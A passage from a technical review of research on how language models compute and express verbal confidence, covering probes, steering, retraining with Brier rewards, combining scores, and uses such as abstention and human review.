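*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence when the prompt requests it or earlier, while processing the answer. The main tests used Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The prompt contained a question, the answer the model had produced in an earlier call, and a line break, followed by a request for one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

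The steering vector was the average activation on 25 questions rated "Almost certain" minus the average on 25 rated "No chance". The model answered all 50 correctly, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the later rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21–25 of 62. At the prompt's last token, where the model produces the rating, the effect peaked at layers 30–35. Steering at the token just after the line break didn't change the rating, although probes could detect information about both confidence and correctness there.

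Patching also pointed to the line break. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the rating fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. The researchers also swapped line-break activations between questions. A high-confidence question's rating fell more when the new activations came from a low-confidence question than when they came from another high-confidence question.

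The last test blocked attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on earlier ones. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the last token to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Cutting the last token's links to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With the full prompt, cutting the direct link to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could still reach the last token through the hundred or more tokens in between.

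Together these tests are strong evidence that the model forms much of its rating while reading the answer and retrieves it later. It is less certain that this happens automatically, because the prompt opens by introducing an answer that the model gave before, which may itself be a cue that a review is coming. The recovery was also only partial (24%), so other routes may contribute to the rating.

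The results help explain why stated and token confidence correlate weakly. The activations just before the answer determine the probabilities of its first token, but steering and patching them had no effect on stated confidence. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained another 38 percentage points. Noise in the ratings accounts for only part of the weak correlation. Two ratings of the same answer, from different prompts, correlated at 0.63. Correcting for this noise with Spearman's attenuation formula raises the correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities only from 0.32 to about 0.40.

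Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer than token probabilities do, but it predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average token log-probability. The extra 38 points of variance are in the rating, not in correctness, and could include the readiness to commit that Kumaran proposed in the abstention study.

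### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the activation direction that predicts accuracy with the one that predicts stated confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and TruthfulQA. They prompted the models in three ways: to give only an answer (the solving prompt), to state only how confident they were that they could answer (the rating prompt), and to do both (the joint prompt).

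To measure accuracy on a question, they drew 50 answers and took the share that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the solving prompt predicted this share with an R² of up to 0.55 on new questions, before the model had written anything. A probe on the rating prompt predicted the stated number with an R² of up to 0.85. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer:

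cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| · |w₂|)

A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, or orthogonal. This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because the readings of two perpendicular probes can still correlate. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the readings is

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose two of the numbers in h correlate at 0.9 across questions. A probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, but their readings still correlate at 0.9.

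In further tests, Miao and Ungar found ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, then searched the first five of each for the combinations whose readings correlated most. The highest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and peaked at 0.40. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its R². In this model, the two quantities are therefore largely separate but still related. The peak of 0.40 is about equal to the average correlation between GPT-4's stated and token confidence.

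The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values. The cosine similarity between the two directions was up to +0.26 under the rating prompt and as low as −0.63 under the joint prompt. Under the joint prompt, then, the activations that went with high stated confidence resembled those for questions the model tends to get wrong.

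They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats effort on a hard problem as a sign of engagement. But in their joint prompt they ask for the number first and the solution afterwards, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written either. So the reasoning can't have changed the activations, though the request for a solution may have.

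### Steering the stated number towards the probe

Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence. On mathematics questions, Mistral's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% with strong negative steering and 99.0% with strong positive steering. Steering vectors built from mathematics questions also worked on the other question sets, and vectors from base models worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

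It is less clear what these vectors represent. The researchers added notes to the rating prompt to get a wide range of stated numbers for each question, and one note included an instruction to stay below 20 for most problems. Comparing high and low ratings of the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of the notes. The vectors may therefore encode an instruction to give low numbers more than they encode the model's own uncertainty.

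Their correction combines the accuracy probe and the steering vector. The probe predicts the model's accuracy on a question, and isotonic regression calibrates the prediction. The researchers then choose the steering strength that, on average, makes the model's stated confidence equal the calibrated prediction, and have the model state its confidence under that steering. On mathematics, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

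These improvements are large, but they may come entirely from the probe. The steered number approximately copies the probe's calibrated prediction, and the comparison includes neither that prediction nor a stated confidence put through the same isotonic regression. Each figure compares the average of 50 stated numbers per question with accuracy over 50 answers, so the results don't apply to a single reply. Steering along other directions has been less effective. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) found that steering along directions for a question's ambiguity improved calibration only sporadically.

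### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of the network that push the number up. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took confident wrong answers, put the true answer in their place, and kept the cases where this made a high rating much less likely. They measured the change with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

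L = average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of low numbers (0 to 30)

They then traced which connections between components accounted for the change in L. The 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, alone reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. For each model, at least eight of the ten most important components recurred across three question sets.

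In a control experiment on Qwen, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with the truth, another wrong answer or an unrelated phrase. For example, they replaced "architect", the model's answer for Henry Feilden's occupation, with "politician" (the truth), "priest" or "board game". On average, L fell by 8.5 for the truth, 7.7 for the other wrong answer and 8.7 for the unrelated phrase. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, largely regardless of whether it is true. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that models assigned about as much confidence to their own wrong answers as to the correct ones.

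Most of the components also differ from those that recall facts. When the researchers traced Qwen's factual recall in the same way, only three of the ten most important components were the same. If different parts of the network produce the answer and the rating, it is less surprising that errors in recall don't always lower the rating.

Steering the ten components lowered ECE substantially. For Llama on questions about obscure subjects, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 and the Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.146. Slightly stronger steering lowered ECE further, to 0.020, but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The answers were already fixed, so steering could not change the uncertainty term of the Brier score, and the rise almost certainly came from lower resolution. The stronger setting lowered ECE partly by making the ratings more alike.

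Platt scaling, which uses marked answers to fit a logistic curve from stated confidence to accuracy, gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four settings compared (0.016 against 0.103 in one of them). Steering is therefore more useful here as causal evidence than as a way to calibrate scores. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gives similar evidence for Qwen3 4B. Strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty corrected about 94% of the cases in which the model had expressed certainty in an uncertain scenario.

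### A forecasting probe with better calibration but the same ranking

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two general-purpose models and on forecasting models, which answer questions such as where a court hearing will take place. The prompts usually include news articles. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answered 302 test questions ten times each and stated a probability with each answer.

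| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe and the stated number ranked answers equally well. The stated number was close to the actual accuracy when it was below 0.5 but too high when it was above. Answers with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The probe's advantage is better calibration, which it learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Using the same labels to fit an increasing function to the stated numbers would probably remove much of the difference without access to activations.

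The study's mathematics test supports this. Sarfati and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 8B to state calibrated confidence and tested it on competition problems. After isotonic regression, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). But the probe ranked answers better than token confidence, the best alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. The problems came from two competitions of very different difficulty, so the probe could have gained some of that lead by recognizing problems from the harder one.

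The GLM-4.5-Air results are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated number. After the researchers removed responses that mentioned a probability during the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher than the stated number's (95% interval: 0.069 to 0.149). Many GLM-4.7-Flash responses drafted the answer in the reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. Without those responses, the probe's lead fell to 0.055, with an interval that includes zero.

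Much of what the Eternis probe detects may come from the prompt. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The model answered 86–94% of questions correctly when an article contained the answer and 26–33% otherwise, so a probe could do well by detecting only whether the answer was there. Stated confidence also depends mainly on the prompt. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the average stated confidence for each question with reasoning had a correlation of 0.90 with the average without it.

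The probe's score and the stated probability respond to some of the same changes in the input. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article or inserted a misleading one, the sizes of the resulting changes in the two measures had a correlation of 0.57.

### Whether models know more than they say

A classifier trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect can often predict correctness from a model's activations better than the model's stated confidence does. Sarfati and colleagues describe overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge, and Miao and Ungar call it a failure to read out what the model already knows. Both claims go further than this evidence, because the classifier learns from the labels which activation patterns go with errors. The model itself may not use those patterns, and they may reflect the question more than the answer.

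The question alone gives a fairly good indication of whether a model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations after the question and before the first token of the answer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge questions, and did better than stated confidence. Like P(IK), the probe's score is computed before the answer, so it is the same for right and wrong answers to a question.

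Simpler features sometimes do as well as activations, or better. Word counts performed as well as many of the probes that Ghosh and colleagues trained. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based only on length beat both probes in all 20 runs at finding where reasoning went wrong.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controlled for the question more directly. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times per token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. This test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer by that point. But on 1,164 further puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the puzzle predicted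 correctness about as well as the probe.

Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same puzzle, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detects something about the particular response. But a second language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well. Much of the information was therefore in the text the first model had already written. The same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics.

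Probes also often fail on new data. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions. They suspected that ordinary probes rely on features such as answer length, which can go with correctness in one dataset and not in another. In their alternative, they append "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe predicts whether that word is appropriate. Every answer appears with both words, so length alone can't predict the label. These are the AUROCs:

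| Model and probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, with appended word | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with appended word | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, with appended word | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Appending the word improved results on new data in five of six cases, but it doesn't fully rule out shortcuts. If long answers tend to be wrong, a probe can learn that "False" is usually appropriate after a long answer and "True" after a short one. The study's main probes are small neural networks, which can easily learn such combinations. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the new labels may not account for the whole improvement.

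*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes a stronger case that models have information their stated confidence doesn't use. Its probes detected when a model was working from corrupted input, while stated confidence depended mainly on whether the final output looked plausible. The paper also warns that a probe that reads a model's state well may not predict its behaviour.

Some of this information can reach the output if the model is asked differently. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared a probe with P(True) on medical questions. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.05 and 0.04 on two small Gemma models, but it was equal to P(True)'s on Llama 3 8B and within 0.01 of it on Qwen2.5 7B. On the Llama and Qwen models, P(True) also varied less than the probe when the question style changed. For models of that size, a developer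 who has access to token probabilities may gain little accuracy from a probe, although the probe can give its score before the model starts to answer.

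## Experiments that retrain models or combine scores

Probes leave the model unchanged, but developers can also retrain a model until its confidence matches its accuracy on the training questions. Different rules for assigning confidence can fit the same training questions, so developers can't tell from a good fit how the score will behave on other questions.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

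In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. As with P(IK), the prediction comes before the answer. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option, and training minimizes the squared difference between this probability and the prediction. The training fits a probe on the last layer and adjusts the model through LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model can no longer answer questions with the added weights, so a developer would have to run it once with them for the prediction and once without them for the answer.

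Before training, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the new score had a correlation of 0.73 on held-out topics, and every model improved on every question set. The 0.04 figure probably understates what prompting can do, because the instruction-tuned models received raw text without their usual chat format.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained score with the concentration of the model's answer probabilities, which they call output consistency:

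concentration = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. It is closely related to sample agreement, since a model with concentrated probabilities gives the same answer in nearly every sample. For Qwen3.5 9B, the trained score had these correlations:

| Training and test questions | With accuracy | With concentration |
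|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical test covered whole specialties, such as ophthalmology, that were absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their scores also followed concentration more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, scores followed concentration more closely the further a question was from the training data (r = 0.49).

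The order of learning fits this account. On science and medicine, the score first came to track concentration. With more training, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

A score that follows concentration misses errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The concentration is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but the accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5's trained score never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was near zero on many of them.

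This floor has a simple explanation. If the probability pᵢ on each option is also the chance that the option is correct, the expected accuracy is

E(accuracy) = Σ pᵢ²

With four options, this is never below 0.25. To predict a lower value, the model would need evidence against its top answer, and that evidence would probably have led it to a different answer. A stronger correlation with concentration than with accuracy doesn't prove that the training failed. Predictions based on a model's probabilities usually correlate more with those probabilities, because accuracy also depends on facts the model lacks.

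The last layer directly determines the option probabilities, so a probe there could just be copying them. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained the probe on the middle of the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared. On science and medicine, the score still followed concentration, so copying from the last layer doesn't explain that relationship.

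Stated confidence was an easy baseline to beat. The concentration of the option probabilities would be harder to beat, since anyone with those probabilities can compute it without training.

### Supervised training on marked answers

An earlier recipe trains on whole answers marked right or wrong. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, treated this as a classification problem. The usual objective, for an answer with outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and predicted confidence c, is

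loss = −[y · ln c + (1 − y) · ln(1 − c)]

In one study, training on a thousand marked answers was enough to beat prompting methods, and fine-tuning the model with LoRA worked better than training a probe on fixed activations. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but barely changed the AUROC (0.702 to 0.716). The trained models could also predict whether other models' answers were right, so they had learned something more general than how to judge their own answers.

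Training can also teach a model to state in one reply the confidence that repeated sampling would give. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the target confidence for each question rose from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli describes this as distilling sample agreement, but the targets depend on an answer key, so a question that gets the same wrong answer ten times has a target of 5% despite perfect agreement.

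Cacioli registered the plan in advance. The training set included only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of these had high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the registered rules.

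After seeing the failure, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, had an AUROC of 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. Without the filter, accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as with it, so the filter hadn't protected accuracy either.

The retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It stated 5% for about half its answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for the rest, of which 77.1% were right. A probe on the original model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.805, so the retrained model's stated confidence didn't capture all the information in the activations. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but that score counts how many samples are right, which a deployed system couldn't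 know.

On MMLU, which the training didn't include, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy apparently from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on trivia is unlikely to have taught the model that much. Some of the gain may come from a change in the format of its replies, since Cacioli used a different program to read each version's answers. The positive results also come from one model and one training run.

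*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made a model's stated confidence match the uncertainty in its direct answers more closely. Interventions on the model's activations then changed its stated confidence while largely preserving accuracy.

### Why a Brier reward favours honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q, and a program computes a reward. The standard reward for reasoning models is y, which ignores q and pays as much for a lucky guess as for knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

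R = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

E(q − y)² = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. Squaring the distance is essential because with the plain distance between q and y, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.40 for stating 1.0, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

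When q equals p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse one. Without the y in the reward, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get the highest possible reward, because it has no penalty. Replacing the squared penalty with the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, brings this problem back. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

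Like a reward for correctness alone, this reward should push sample agreement above credence. In the earlier example, the expected reward is 0.36 for answering Rio with a confidence of 0.6 and 0.16 for answering Salvador with a confidence of 0.4, so the model does best by always answering Rio. Training can therefore improve stated confidence while moving it further from sample agreement.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets:

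| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token confidence of the same model | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier for the same model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, with Brier penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

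Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the Brier penalty (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). But token confidence ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the newly trained stated confidence did, and recalibration could probably have fixed token confidence's ECE. The other question sets provide stronger evidence for the penalty, because stated confidence had the best ranking and calibration there. But its ECE on those sets was high, at 0.21, and the model's confidences in incompatible answers to unfamiliar questions still added up to more than 1.

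The HotpotQA result may also be easier to achieve than it looks, because Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. A model could do fairly well by noticing that information was missing. When they trained on mathematics instead, the separate classifier ranked mathematics answers better than the stated confidence did (0.78 against 0.67).

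Some of the improvement came from having the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the average reply length fell from 249 tokens to 113.

### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that saturation before training therefore limits what the reward can achieve. Suppose a model states the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ. On average, and before the adjustments that training algorithms make, the reward changes that value's logit in proportion to

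πᵢ · (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and ū is the average over all the values. Say an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its replies and 0.30 in the other 2%. The push towards 0.30 is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.106, which is 13 times as large.

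Wang and colleagues therefore added a round of supervised training first. They drew 50 responses to each question and gave each response the target

target = ½ · (share of responses that are right) + ½ · y

If 30% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.15. This separates right responses from wrong ones while keeping the average target at 0.30, equal to the accuracy on the question. The researchers then balanced the data so that each target value was equally common. They trained the model on the confidence targets for every response but on the reasoning from only the right ones, to avoid teaching it bad solutions.

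They also compared training targets based on other scores. After supervised training alone, the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics was 0.797 with the mixed target, 0.747 with token confidence as the target, and 0.577 with the share of similar responses as the target. The last result is a poor test of sample agreement because that version was trained only on correct responses, so nothing in its data linked low confidence to errors.

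For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight sets of other questions:

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Supervised targets only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
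| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Supervised targets, then Brier penalty | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Outside mathematics, supervised training alone nearly halved the ECE but made the ranking worse. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that models learn their own accuracy mainly for questions like those in training. Adding the supervised round before the Brier reward considerably improved calibration on non-mathematical questions, but improved ranking only a little. The supervised round had similar benefits with four other reinforcement learning methods.

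### When combining scores helps

Retraining requires access to the weights and usually a set of marked answers. Many ways of combining scores need neither. If two scores on the same scale of variation have correlations r₁ and r₂ with correctness and r₁₂ with each other, the correlation of their average with correctness is

r_average = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

If two scores each correlate at 0.4 with correctness, their average correlates at 0.52 when the scores correlate at 0.2 with each other, but at only 0.41 when they correlate at 0.9. Weak agreement between scores can therefore be an advantage when combining them. But adding a poor score can make the average worse than the better score alone. If one score correlates at 0.5 with correctness, the other at 0.1, and the two at 0.2 with each other, the average correlates at 0.39. Weights fitted to answers marked correct or incorrect would avoid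 this.

Confidence-weighted voting combines a score with sample agreement. In the version by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a response with confidence cᵢ gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ exp(cⱼ / T)

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. A very high T gives an ordinary vote, while a T near 0 selects the single most confident response. The choice matters because P(True) values tend to be close together, so a low T is needed to separate them. The 46% saving with P(True) depended partly on this weighting, and fell to 32% when the raw scores were the weights.

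The gain in accuracy was much smaller. With ten samples for both methods, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by 1.1% relative to an ordinary vote, and weighting by a stated confidence from 0 to 100 raised it by 0.4%. The savings look large because accuracy rises slowly as samples are added, so an ordinary vote needs many more samples to match even a small gain. Weighting can't change the result when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

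Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, combined sample agreement with a corrected form of stated confidence or P(True). Their method has the model generate alternative answers (distractors) and rate its confidence in each one separately. If the confidences for all the answers add up to more than 1, the method divides the confidence in the original answer by that total. A second model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. The final score is the average of the corrected confidence and sample agreement.

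Suppose the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 for Rio, 0.60 for Salvador and 0.35 for São Paulo when prompted about each separately. These sum to 1.90, so the corrected confidence in Rio is 0.95 / 1.90 = 0.50. Averaging this with the earlier sample agreement of 0.70 gives 0.60.

This method lowered ECE by an average of 0.099 compared with the next best method on trivia, and by 0.092 on SimpleQA with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ten model calls, it did better than sample agreement with 100. Lowering inflated scores reduces ECE even if it doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so these figures are stronger evidence of better calibration than of better ranking. But the correction can also improve ranking, because it separates answers that all had a confidence near 1.

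Direct evidence also shows that the two components differ. On 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3 8B was most likely to generate matched the one it rated highest only 592 times. But when both components reflect the same false belief, combining them corrects little, because the model rates the distractors low, the total stays near 1, and every sample repeats the error.

Averaging repeated readings of the same score helps only a little. Damani and colleagues had their trained model analyse the same answer several times and averaged the confidences it stated. The Brier score improved only modestly, because those confidences were already similar. In Wang and colleagues' study, scoring the majority answer by its average stated confidence gave an AUROC of 0.876 on mathematics, compared with 0.863 for single responses.

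A second model can provide information that the first one lacks. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), written when GPT-4 returned no token probabilities, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar combined GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probabilities for the same questions. This raised the average area under the accuracy-coverage curve from 0.805 to 0.846 over 12 question sets. Some of the gain probably came from breaking ties among GPT-4's stated confidence scores. A second model helps more with the first model's consistent errors if it doesn't make the same ones, but Ding's small comparison suggests that even models from different companies share many of them.

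## What happens when people and systems rely on the scores

Retraining or combining scores can improve them on a test set, but how good they need to be depends on how a system uses them. A clinic with time to check 100 answers a day only needs scores that identify the 100 most doubtful ones. A company that promises customers an error rate of at most 5% needs to know which score cutoff keeps errors within that limit, and the cutoff has to keep working when customers ask about new topics.

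### What each use requires

| Use | What happens to low-scoring answers | What the score needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | The system withholds them | A threshold with a known error rate |
| Deferring to a human | A person reviews them | Good ranking if review time is fixed, otherwise a threshold |
| Routing | A stronger or more specialized model answers instead | Good ranking, and a second model that does better on those cases |
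| Screening automated judgements | A person checks them, or researchers drop them | Good ranking that doesn't favour one kind of case |
| Warning users | The user sees the score | Good calibration and a clear meaning |

Every use of the scores depends on their relationship to correctness staying fairly stable on new data, but thresholds depend on it most. If questions get harder and all the scores stay high, the clinic's queue still contains the 100 most doubtful answers, but the company no longer keeps its promise.

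Confidence that an answer is correct is also different from confidence that an action is safe. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that a folder contains only old backups, and it can delete the folder or ask first. If asking costs D and a wrong deletion costs L, deleting is better on average only when

(1 − p) · L < D, or p > 1 − D / L

If a wrong deletion is 20 times as bad as asking first, the agent should delete only when its confidence is above 0.95. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.999. An agent whose confidence falls between these thresholds should delete in the first case and ask in the second, but scores that cluster near the top of the scale can't separate the two cases.

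The formula also covers only mistakes. A correctness score doesn't measure whether an agent has permission to run a command that will work, or whether a chatbot's correct answer helps someone make a poison. In Kumaran's tests, stated confidence also partly tracked the model's readiness to commit, so it may be highest for actions the agent is already committed to taking.

### When a second score helps

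Since different scores often disagree, a developer might flag an answer for review whenever either of two scores is low. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and each score flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The benefit of the second score depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first:

| Rule | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Error rate among the rest |
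|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 120 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Either score, independent misses | 168 | 152 | 4.7% |
| Either score, same errors missed | 120 | 152 | 11.0% |
| Both scores, independent misses | 72 | 8 | 13.9% |

Each score misses 40% of the wrong answers. If the misses are independent, both scores miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them, and the rule catches the other 168. If both scores miss the same 80 errors, the second score sends reviewers 72 more right answers and catches no additional errors. The third row assumes that the scores still flag right answers independently. Requiring both scores to be low misses most of the errors, but 90% of the answers it flags are wrong, which could suit a system that withholds answers without review.

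Part of the gain in the second row comes from flagging more answers. A developer could also flag 320 answers with a single score by loosening its threshold. If that score's values for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would then catch about 153 errors, so adding the second score catches about 15 more.

Between the extremes, the number of errors caught depends on the correlation φ between the two scores' flags among wrong answers only:

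errors caught = 200 · (0.84 − 0.24φ)

At φ = 0.5, the rule catches 144 errors. Most researchers report correlations over all answers, which aren't enough to estimate φ, because two scores can often disagree on correct answers and still both be high for the same wrong ones. To estimate φ, a developer needs to take a set of known errors and count how many both scores miss.

There is some evidence that scores can complement each other on such errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, built ProbeGuard on top of a medical question-answering program that samples eight answers at a time from Qwen3 8B. On 746 exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round, and on 100 of these they were wrong. Sample agreement cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within this group, much as with Ding's confident errors, because every question has the same score.

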